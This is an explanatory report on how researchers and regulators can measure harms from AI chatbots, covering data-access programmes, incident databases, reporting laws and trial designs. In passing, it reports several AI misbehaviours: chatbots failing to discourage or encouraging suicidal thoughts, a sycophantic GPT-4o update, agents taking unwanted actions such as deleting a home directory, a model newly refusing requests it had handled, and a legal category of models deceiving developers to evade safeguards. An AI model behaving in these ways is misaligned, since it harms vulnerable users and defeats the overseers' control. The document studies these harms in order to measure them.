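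A new test account also lacks the history that a regular user's account has built up. Olaizola Rosenblat notes that ChatGPT can draw on a memory of earlier sessions and uses what the user has revealed in the current one. Someone who has discussed depression with it for months may get a different answer from a researcher who asks the same question from a new account. Researchers can give their accounts a history first, but that takes time, and they have to guess what a realistic history looks like.

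Advertising would be a good subject for this method. In August 2026, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT across 31 European markets to people on its free and cheapest plans. Advertisers can supply "context hints" that describe conversations where their products may be relevant. A researcher could use test accounts to describe symptoms or a divorce, and record which ads appear.

The accounts are cheap, but the researcher may run a legal risk. If a company's terms of use forbid automated access, it can close the accounts or threaten to sue.

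### Anthropic's 2026 pilot

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups run their own studies on data about how people use Claude: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), it already had relationships with all three and chose them because they had expertise it lacked.

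The researchers wrote questions, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point, and a tool called Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio) had Claude answer them for every conversation in a sample. For multiple-choice questions, the tool counts the answers. For open-ended ones, it groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster. The tool drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. The researchers received only the descriptions and counts, and never saw the conversations.

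Each group's results covered roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude.ai chatbot, while METR studied Claude Code, a tool for programmers. Anthropic included only people on individual plans, not its business or API customers, so the pilot could not have found harms in a bank's or hospital's own assistant.

By contract, Anthropic could review the work only for users' privacy, its own confidential information, information that might help people break its usage policies, and the accuracy of the research. The groups can publish results that embarrass the company. Anthropic paid for the analysis and asked the groups to correct some of their descriptions of its tool.

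Anthropic also removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, covering about 3% to 4% of the conversations. It says it did this only where a cluster described how users had got around its safeguards, and that it told the researchers each time. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected bad wording had made them misleading. These reasons are sensible, but Anthropic's staff made the final decision about what to share, and the researchers could not check what they were missing.

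Stanford found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and often brought Claude consequential work, particularly legal and financial questions. In Oxford's early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. METR's preliminary analysis suggests that newer models save programmers more time than older ones. None of the three groups set out to count harms.

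Before Anthropic published the clusters, it gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from them. The team identified nobody, but it linked one cluster to a popular piece of open-source software because the cluster's description echoed the software's own wording. Anthropic does not regard this as a breach of privacy, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. A higher minimum would protect users better but hide more of the rare events that someone looking for serious harm most needs to see.

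### How the pilot's method can go wrong

The results depend heavily on how researchers word their questions. If they ask what the assistant did wrong, Claude will name a fault in every conversation, even when there was none, so Anthropic advises allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". The cluster descriptions can also be exaggerated, because the instructions for writing them favour labels that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Ordinary agreement with a user may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy", so a search of the published data for sycophancy could overcount it.

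Researchers would normally catch such mistakes by reading some of the conversations, but here nobody can. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not, because each new round of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they practised on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, because WildChat has more casual and creative conversations, and a question that works on requests for stories may fail on a request to check a contract.

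In an earlier check, Anthropic found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster. But that check covered only clusters based on the topic of a conversation, not those based on Claude's behaviour or the user's emotions, which matter more for research on harm. Anthropic warns against using clusters to measure how common a harm is. Multiple-choice questions are better for counting, although they still rely on Claude's judgement.

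The tool also draws a new random sample for each study instead of following the same people over time, so it cannot show whether someone is becoming dependent. As a partial remedy for the tool's limits, Anthropic's staff or an outside auditor could label a few hundred random conversations by hand and publish how often Claude's labels were wrong. The researchers would learn the error rate without reading anyone's messages.

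### Other companies

Anthropic believes its pilot was the first to let outsiders run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. OpenAI has instead worked with academics on its own studies, such as the economist David Deming, who co-authored its large 2025 study of ChatGPT use. This brings in outside expertise, but a co-author of a company's study is less independent than a group that picks its own question and can publish whatever it finds.

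Companies can also withdraw access they have granted. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and how Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying social media, in 2024. A researcher planning a five-year study of chatbot users therefore cannot count on a pilot programme for access. For Google, some access already comes from the DSA and so does not depend on the company's goodwill.

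### Access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a right to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two routes. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data to study "systemic risks", such as risks to elections, minors or mental well-being, and to judge whether the company is doing enough about them. Under Article 40(12), researchers can get publicly accessible data without this vetting. On a social network that includes public posts, but chats with a chatbot are private, so this route will probably reveal little about them.

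AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is already using the vetted route to study AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. It wants to know whether the summaries threaten media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to come under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply. From then on OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, submit to yearly audits and give vetted researchers access to data, or face fines of up to 6% of its global revenue.

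The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) clearly covers ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, but whether it covers the rest of ChatGPT is disputed. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) uses a local election to show how narrow the designation may be. The DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates, but it may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for.

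Vermeulen and Lemoine think a broader reading is possible, because OpenAI must also assess risks from systems related to its search service, which could include the chat function. The decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, which they consider consistent with earlier designations, such as Snapchat's, which covered its social network but not its messaging. They leave open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right. The boundary between search and chat will be awkward in any case, since ChatGPT may search the web automatically for one answer and not for another in the same conversation.

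The Commission might have avoided this problem by calling ChatGPT a platform, like Facebook. But platforms have some protection from liability because their content comes from users. Stan argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that a chatbot's answers are someone else's content. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the Commission would have reached a different conclusion about a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok.

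The choice of reading matters a lot for research on harm. Under the narrow reading, a vetted researcher could ask how ChatGPT selects sources about a vaccine, but perhaps not how it responds to someone who has stopped taking their medication.

Researchers and companies also disagree about what researchers can request. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the DSA never defines "data", and that companies take it to mean anonymous, aggregated datasets that the companies define in advance. If that interpretation prevails, vetted researchers may get something like Anthropic's clusters, which would be just as hard to check. Access to advertising data may also be disputed. OpenAI must publish a record of its ads and the main criteria for targeting them, but Olaizola Rosenblat expects that it may resist disclosing the context hints.

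### Tiered access and its critics

Strauss and colleagues propose a broader system, modelled on the disclosure of trades in financial markets. For high-risk uses of AI, companies would provide three streams of data:

- event logs with privacy protection;
- traces of the steps a system took, such as which leaflet the pharmacy's assistant fetched;
- records of each model's version, training methods and known limitations.

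Together, these would let a researcher trace a bad answer to the model and settings that produced it. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. The law would protect companies that share data and researchers who probe their products, and would punish misuse.

Privacy is the most obvious objection. In the donated ChatGPT histories, 35% of all conversations and about half of those on health contained personal data. Strauss and colleagues would protect the event logs with differential privacy, which means adding random noise to results so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data went into them. In a standard version, where each user can add at most one to a count, the noise shifts the count by 1/ε on average, and a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. With ε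 at 0.1, the average shift is 10, which hardly affects a count of 5,000 people who asked about paracetamol but makes a count useless if only five people were recommended a lethal dose.

The tiers would partly address this, since auditors could examine the rare cases in confidence while academics worked with the noisy counts. The Imperial College test is also encouraging, but it involved only short descriptions of large groups. Individual logs and traces reveal far more, so they would need a much stricter test.

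Companies can also object that traces and training records would show competitors how their products work. Confidentiality agreements would help, and the DSA similarly combines access for researchers with safeguards for trade secrets. Most research on harm does not need details of how a model was built. For example, a researcher counting wrong doses in a model's answers needs the question, the answer and the version number.

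Liability is the hardest problem. Strauss and colleagues accept that companies have a rational motive to withhold their logs from plaintiffs, so they want a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for those who share data or study it in good faith. Their model is the protection American banks have from civil lawsuits over the reports they must file about suspicious transactions, as long as they file in good faith.

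The comparison is weaker than it looks, because banks send these reports to a government agency and must keep their existence secret, whereas researchers want to publish. It also doesn't settle how much a safe harbour for AI companies should cover. If it protects a company only from being sued for handing over its logs, an injured user could still sue over what the logs reveal, and the company would still want to hide them. If it also covers the harm itself, injured people would lose their right to compensation for the sake of the research. The narrow version seems fairer, but it would need to come with a duty to share logs, because few companies would volunteer them.

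Protecting researchers is easier to justify. A researcher who uses test accounts to check whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice takes nothing from an injured user, and may give that user's lawyer better evidence. The law would still need to define good faith, so that fraudsters could not claim the protection by calling themselves researchers, and to limit what researchers may do with other people's data.

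## Estimating how often harm occurs

Without usage logs, people usually estimate how much harm AI does from lists of reported incidents, which are growing fast. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The count in the other large collection, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reached 435 a month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Booth (2026) cited rising incident reports when he wrote in *TIME* that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer.

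An incident count is the product of three numbers:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harms that someone records

The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55%. If use of AI doubled in that time and the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, the rate of harm relative to use fell by about 22%. If use stayed the same but journalists became one and a half times as likely to cover AI failures, the rate hardly changed. Aviation safety also has to be measured relative to use. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, but a raw count of deaths would hide much of that progress because people now fly much more.

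Press attention also shifts between subjects. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes, some of which take up a growing share of coverage while others come and go or decline. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that the AI Incident Database keeps revising its counts for earlier years, so a comparison depends partly on when someone downloaded the data.

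### How the two databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database relies on people to send in news articles, court filings and social media posts. When Mengesha, Owen and colleagues examined it for *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), it had 1,460 incidents from 5,866 submissions. Just 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of those submissions, mostly after coming across a story in their ordinary reading.

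Human editors then decide what to include. They follow the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. They ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system, but they do not try to settle whether every allegation is true. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not, and neither does a wrong chatbot answer that nobody relies on.

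The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort the events involving AI into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated news. Articles published more than four days after an event are likely to enter the monitor as a separate event, so a death and a lawsuit over it months later may count as two incidents. This is one reason the OECD's total of 9,218 incidents does not mean it has found six times as many harms as the AI Incident Database.

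Both collections miss far more cases than they record. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a case must pass through. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and tell someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. If half the cases got through each stage, only one in 64 would enter the database. The case of the man who damaged his liver after a correct answer from the pharmacy's assistant would probably drop out at the second stage, because he would blame the cold remedy.

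Harms are more likely to reach the database if they are sudden and dramatic and affect English speakers who can make themselves heard. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in America with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes. In the second case, no borrower can afford to sue, no journalist hears of it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem. Atherton and McGregor themselves tell researchers not to treat the database's counts as safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure.

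### A method for separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues borrow methods from epidemiologists, who are used to incomplete reports about populations of unknown size. An analyst starts with a question that specifies who has the opportunity to be harmed, which countable harm to measure, and over what period. For the pharmacy, the question might be how many customers who ask the assistant about paracetamol take more than the safe dose each year. Writing the question down stops the analyst from counting overdoses in one year and complaints in the next.

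The analyst then estimates both harm and exposure for two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

1. direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as a register of vehicle crashes;
2. a combination of partial sources, such as surveys and company figures;
3. a plausible range from experts;
4. no estimate at all, if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

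The number of harms recorded in incident databases is mainly useful as a minimum for the true number. A case falls into one of four categories, depending on the trends in exposure and harm rate.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm rate | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protection for those still exposed |
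| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue as before |

If the evidence cannot establish both trends, the case is "unclassifiable". The labels describe only direction. Total harm can grow in a "mitigating" case, and a "receding" harm can still be very large.

### Chatbots and self-harm, step by step

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and compare 2024 with 2025.

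The databases were little help in estimating how often harm occurs. A language model found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and estimated that the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these harms came from two broad reports, one of them about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. That report covers users in distress regardless of whether the chatbot responded badly. In the OECD's monitor, matches rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

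They therefore built an estimate from partial sources, in four steps.

ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, of whom about 18%, or 25 million, were American. ChatGPT received roughly 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots at the time, so all chatbots together had about 34 million weekly users in the United States. The same calculation gives 243 million for December 2025.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to all chatbots gives about 51,000 such conversations a week at the start of 2024 and 365,000 at the end of 2025. The yearly totals are about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

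Mengesha and colleagues infer from OpenAI's test results that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired responses in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The drops coincide with the release of GPT-5 in August and an update to it in October. Applying these rates to each month's conversations gives about 2.4 million undesired responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

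The rate was 0.60 in 2024 (2.4 million divided by 4 million) and 0.33 in 2025 (4 million divided by 12 million). The case is classed as "mitigating" because the rate fell by almost half, even though the total rose by two-thirds.

### How far the answer depends on the inputs

The number of users and the 0.15% figure hardly affect the fall in the rate. If the true share of users in distress were 0.3% in both years, exposure and undesired responses would both double and the rate would stay the same. The 2024 rate of 0.60 is the assumed 60%, and the 2025 rate is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by use. The apparent improvement therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models.

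OpenAI deliberately built those tests from examples that were likely to draw out bad answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore probably much too high. The direction of the trend is more certain, because OpenAI also estimates that undesired responses about self-harm and suicide fell by 65% in real use as it introduced the updated model and other safeguards.

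The size of the improvement is less certain. A fall from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, but clinicians who compared the October model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found only 52% fewer undesired answers. If GPT-4o failed 60% of the time, a 52% reduction would leave the October model failing about 29% of the time. The table gives rough recalculations for this and other assumptions, all of which have use growing steadily through 2025.

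| Assumption | Undesired responses, 2024 | Undesired responses, 2025 | Rate, 2024 | Rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in Mengesha and colleagues | 2.4 million | 4.0 million | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| October model fails 29% of the time | 2.4 million | 4.9 million | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Only ChatGPT improved | 2.4 million | 5.2 million | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| No chatbot improved | 2.4 million | 7.2 million | 0.60 | 0.60 |
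| All failure rates are a tenth of those assumed | 0.24 million | 0.4 million | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The third row matters because ChatGPT's share of traffic was shrinking and Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot. The rate could have risen only if chatbots gave worse answers on average in 2025 than in 2024. That is possible, since an update in spring 2025 made GPT-4o sycophantic, but the update's effect would have to outweigh the later improvements.

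Mengesha and colleagues express their uncertainty as probabilities. They assume a 95% chance that each harm estimate is within a factor of two of the truth, and the same chance that each exposure estimate is within a factor of 1.5. They then draw many random values from these ranges and classify each result. Under these assumptions, the rate falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. Because the direction varies between draws, they count only the difference between these figures, about 68%, as classifiable. The final weights are 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

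These decimals are more precise than the method justifies, since the factors of two and 1.5 are rough judgements. The calculation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated the harm figures from the exposure figures. If they overestimated the number of users, both figures are too high and the rate is unaffected. A more worrying source of error is that hard tests may be a poor guide to ordinary conversations. This would affect both years together, which random draws do not represent well.

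None of these numbers measures injuries. OpenAI classes a response as undesired if it does not fully comply with the company's guidelines, which could mean anything from leaving out a crisis line to encouraging someone to die. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. To estimate injuries from bad responses, a researcher would need to know how many people came to harm after a bad response and how many of them would have been harmed anyway. Nobody has published either number. The three individual cases in the OECD's monitor for 2025 can't supply them, because the monitor includes only cases that reached the news, often through lawsuits over chatbot-related deaths.

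The average could also hide a group for whom things are getting worse. Most of the prominent cases involve teenagers, who are also drawn to companion apps that few adults use. Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking the same question about teenagers or companion apps alone. Meanwhile, exposure has kept growing. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports 900 million weekly users. At the 0.15% rate, about 1.35 million of them worldwide would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week.

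### What companies have to report

The frequency of harm is much easier to estimate when a regulator requires reports, as with self-driving cars. American manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes to the road safety agency. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of them involving only property damage. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. Their method gives "mitigating" a weight of 91%. They could not classify AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms or wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, for which no comparable reports exist.

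The EU's AI Act will eventually require something similar for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in hiring and lending. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out what counts as a serious incident:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
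- serious harm to property or the environment.

Companies will have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 after a death and two after a disruption of infrastructure. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty that applies in late 2026 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. It does not cover a pharmacy that builds an assistant on such a model.

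California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies only to developers of the most advanced models and covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
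- outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

The developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, as Sidhu and colleagues note. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report.

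These state laws leave out nearly all the harms in the six areas. A developer would not have to report an overdose after bad advice, a voter sent to the polls too late, a borrower wrongly turned down or a teenager who cannot stop talking to a chatbot. The EU's definition is broader and would include a death, but it leaves out smaller financial losses, dependence short of serious illness, and near misses. None of the three laws requires the reports to be made public. Researchers could not calculate a harm rate from them even if every company complied.

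Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined whether companies monitor their products as the EU's AI Act expects. They used automated text analysis on 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found no public evidence of such monitoring in 77.1% of them. Outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators had detected 95% of the incidents. Both figures are limited evidence of what companies do. As Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge, a database built from public reports will mostly contain faults that outsiders found. The sample also covers incidents from 2020 onwards and from around the world, so many of the companies had no duty under the Act to monitor their products.

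Even if more incidents were reported, it would still be unclear how to count them. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many, and how to count harms when one model harms people through many separate products. If an update to one model caused AI assistants at 50 pharmacies to give 1,000 customers the same incorrect dosing advice, a regulator could record one incident, 50 or 1,000. Only the last figure could be used to calculate a rate per customer. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, which other high-risk industries use to find dangerous conditions before anyone gets hurt.

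### Social media posts as an early signal

People often complain online long before a journalist or regulator takes an interest. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model identified 575,000 posts about harms from AI and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

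Some of these harms are missing from the expert lists that the researchers checked. About 8,500 posts express grief over the loss of an AI companion. These posts surged within days of OpenAI replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and again within days of it retiring GPT-4o for good in February 2026. Posts about AI agents that took unwanted actions, such as deleting a user's home directory, rose steeply in early 2026 as more people began using such agents.

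The number of posts is no better than the number of news stories as a measure of how often harm occurs. It also depends on how much people use AI systems and how willing they are to complain. General frustration features in 45% of the posts, and much of it is with routine faults. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the posts probably underrepresent harms to older people.

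The filter makes mistakes too. When the researchers checked 50 posts it had accepted, 15 were not about harm from AI, which suggests that about 170,000 of the 575,000 accepted posts do not belong. Among 50 rejected posts, only one was relevant, and the researchers report that the filter finds 97% of relevant posts. But that figure is based on equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts, whereas the filter rejected about nine posts for every one it accepted. If one in 50 of the roughly five million rejected posts were relevant, the filter would have missed about 100,000 reports of harm and found only about 80% of the relevant posts. A single missed post is too little evidence for a firm estimate, but when harms are rare, even a small error rate among the rejected cases can mean that a large share of the total is missed.

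## Showing that the AI system caused the harm

A Reddit post or a database entry can show that someone used an AI system and then came to harm. To show that the system caused the harm, a researcher also needs some idea of what would have happened if the person had not used it. Researchers can choose from six main study designs, each suited to a different question.

### Choosing a study design

A randomised trial is the most direct way to find out what a product does to people on average. The pharmacy could randomly choose which visitors to its website see the assistant and which see only the leaflets, and then compare overdoses. With enough visitors, the groups would differ only in whether they were offered the assistant, so the comparison would measure the effect of offering it. The effect of using it can be very different. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a trial of a healthcare chatbot,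 only 17% of patients with access used it, and the estimated effect on those users was roughly five times the effect of offering access. A regulator deciding whether to allow a product needs to know the effect of offering it, but that doesn't tell a customer what to expect from asking it a question, which depends on the effect of use.

Tr
ial results can mislead when the groups stop being comparable. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, against 14% of the two-week group, perhaps because the one-day group was offered a bonus of less than $6 and the two-week group $80. People in the control group may also use AI when they are not supposed to. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026),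 in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who run trials of AI assistance. One expected more cheating than in drug trials, where the control group probably can't get the drug.

Companies and hospitals often introduce a product at some sites before others. If the order is random, researchers can run a stepped-wedge trial, which compares sites that have the product with sites still waiting for it. This design works well for measuring a product's effect on a whole clinic or branch, including people who never use it. But more sites have the product in later months, so a bad flu season near the end could look like an effect of the product. The protocol for a trial in call centres, *Design, rationale and analysis plan for the Stand Up for Health trial*, calls time "a confounder by design", meaning that analysts always have to separate its effect from the product's. One of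 Paskov and colleagues' interviewees thinks researchers should make far more use of companies' phased launches. That works best if the company doesn't choose the order, for example by starting with its richest customers.

When every user gets an update on the same day, nobody is left waiting, and researchers have to compare the periods before and after. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, show how to do this with Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places. They fit a trend to monthly hospital admissions for acute heart problems before the ban, and treat its continuation as the counterfactual. Admissions after the ban were about 11% lower. The general model is:

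Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

Y is the outcome, T is the number of months since the study began, and X is 0 before the change and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the existing trend, β₂ is the jump at the change, and β₃ is the change in slope. Researchers should decide which kind of change they expect before looking at the results, or they may mistake random variation for an effect.

Other events around the same time can distort a before-and-after comparison. A new chatbot model often comes with new safeguards, publicity and an influx of users. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compares reviews of Character.ai's app across versions without following individual users, so a fall in ratings could simply mean that different people were writing reviews. A comparison group unaffected by the update, such as users of a rival chatbot, would help.

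An audit study is well suited to testing whether a system treats similar people differently. Because the researcher changes only one feature, a consistent difference in the outputs must come from that feature. But a name chosen to signal race can also suggest social class, and a language model can give different answers to the same input, so researchers need several names and many repetitions. An audit also measures only the system's output. It cannot show that anyone missed out on a job, because a recruiter may ignore the system's ranking.

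For harms that build up slowly, such as dependence, researchers can survey the same users over months or years. The main problems with this method are that heavy users may have differed from the start and that some people stop using the AI system. Leaving out people who quit after a bad experience could hide the harm. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 108 of 439 participants had stopped using chatbots by the second survey, but the main conclusions were the same with and without them.

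A case report describes what happened to one person in detail. It can show how a harm might happen, and it is more convincing if the problem stops when the person stops using the product and returns when they start again. It can't show how common the harm is, and the timing may be a coincidence. Among a billion chatbot users, tens of thousands would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect.

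### Recurring obstacles

People in difficulty may turn to AI more, which makes AI look harmful even if it is harmless. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. People who used social chatbots more became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use had no significant effect on how connected they later felt. Repeated surveys help to show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, but they do not rule out a third cause, such as a divorce that leads to both.

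The choice of counterfactual can decide the result. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, with three weeks of word games. That comparison is sensible for a pastime, but it can't show whether Replika is better or worse than a friend. The pharmacy's assistant might look dangerous compared with a pharmacist, about as good as a search engine, and very useful compared with no help at all. The fairest comparison is with whatever its users would otherwise have done, and people who can't afford a doctor may well have had no help.

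Models also change during a study. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees found that a model had begun refusing requests it had handled when the team designed its experiment. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), which tested chatbots on pseudoscience, reports that answers from Grok, xAI's chatbot, changed after an unannounced update in November 2025. An update during a trial makes the comparison unfair if it reaches only one group. If it reaches both groups at once, the comparison is still fair, but the result describes a mixture of versions.

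Researchers can often avoid this by using a fixed version of the model through the API, but then they are no longer testing the product, which includes the deployer's own instructions, filters and documents. The Grok researchers tested models through both the API and the public websites, which is a good compromise for a study of outputs. A trial that lasts for months may have to accept the updates and record their dates.

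Much of the harm happens outside the logs. The pharmacy's logs would contain the question about paracetamol but not the liver damage. Some harm also reaches people who never used the product. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Facebook let users share that they had voted. The experiment produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends, so a study of users alone would have missed more than 80% of the effect. Similarly, if a chatbot gave someone a false polling date and they passed it on, a study of the chatbot's users could miss the effect on other people.

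Researchers cannot ethically assign teenagers to a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Zhao and colleagues instead took AI away from people who already used it. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that stopping a habit does not simply reverse its effects. Someone who gives up a language app for a week is unlikely to forget the language, and a two-week study of people quitting smoking could make cigarettes appear to prevent irritability and weight gain. In many cases, it is safer to give a randomly chosen group an extra safeguard, so that nobody gets less protection than usual. Such a trial measures how much harm the safeguard prevents, which is usually less than the total harm.

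### How many people a study needs

Serious harms are rare, and that makes trials enormous. To compare the rate of an outcome in two equal groups, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where p₁ is the rate without the product and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size if it exists.

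OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. We use that figure as the rate without the product and assume the product raises it by a tenth, to 0.165%. The first term is then 7.84, the second is 0.003145 and the divisor is 0.0000000225, so each group needs about 1.1 million people. Among a billion users, that rise would put 150,000 more people in danger. The median trial that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants.

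| Rate without the product | Rate with the product | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.165% | 1,100,000 |
| 0.15% | 0.225% | 52,000 |
| 0.15% | 0.3% | 16,000 |
| 15% | 16.5% | 9,300 |
| 15% | 30% | 120 |

The required number of people falls steeply as the effect grows, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Low take-up shrinks that difference, so it raises the number sharply. If only 17% of the people offered the product used it, as with the healthcare chatbot, each group would need about 36 million people instead of 1.1 million. Detection errors also raise the number. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases. If its software wrongly flagged 0.15% of everyone else, the 1.1 million would rise to about 2.1 million.

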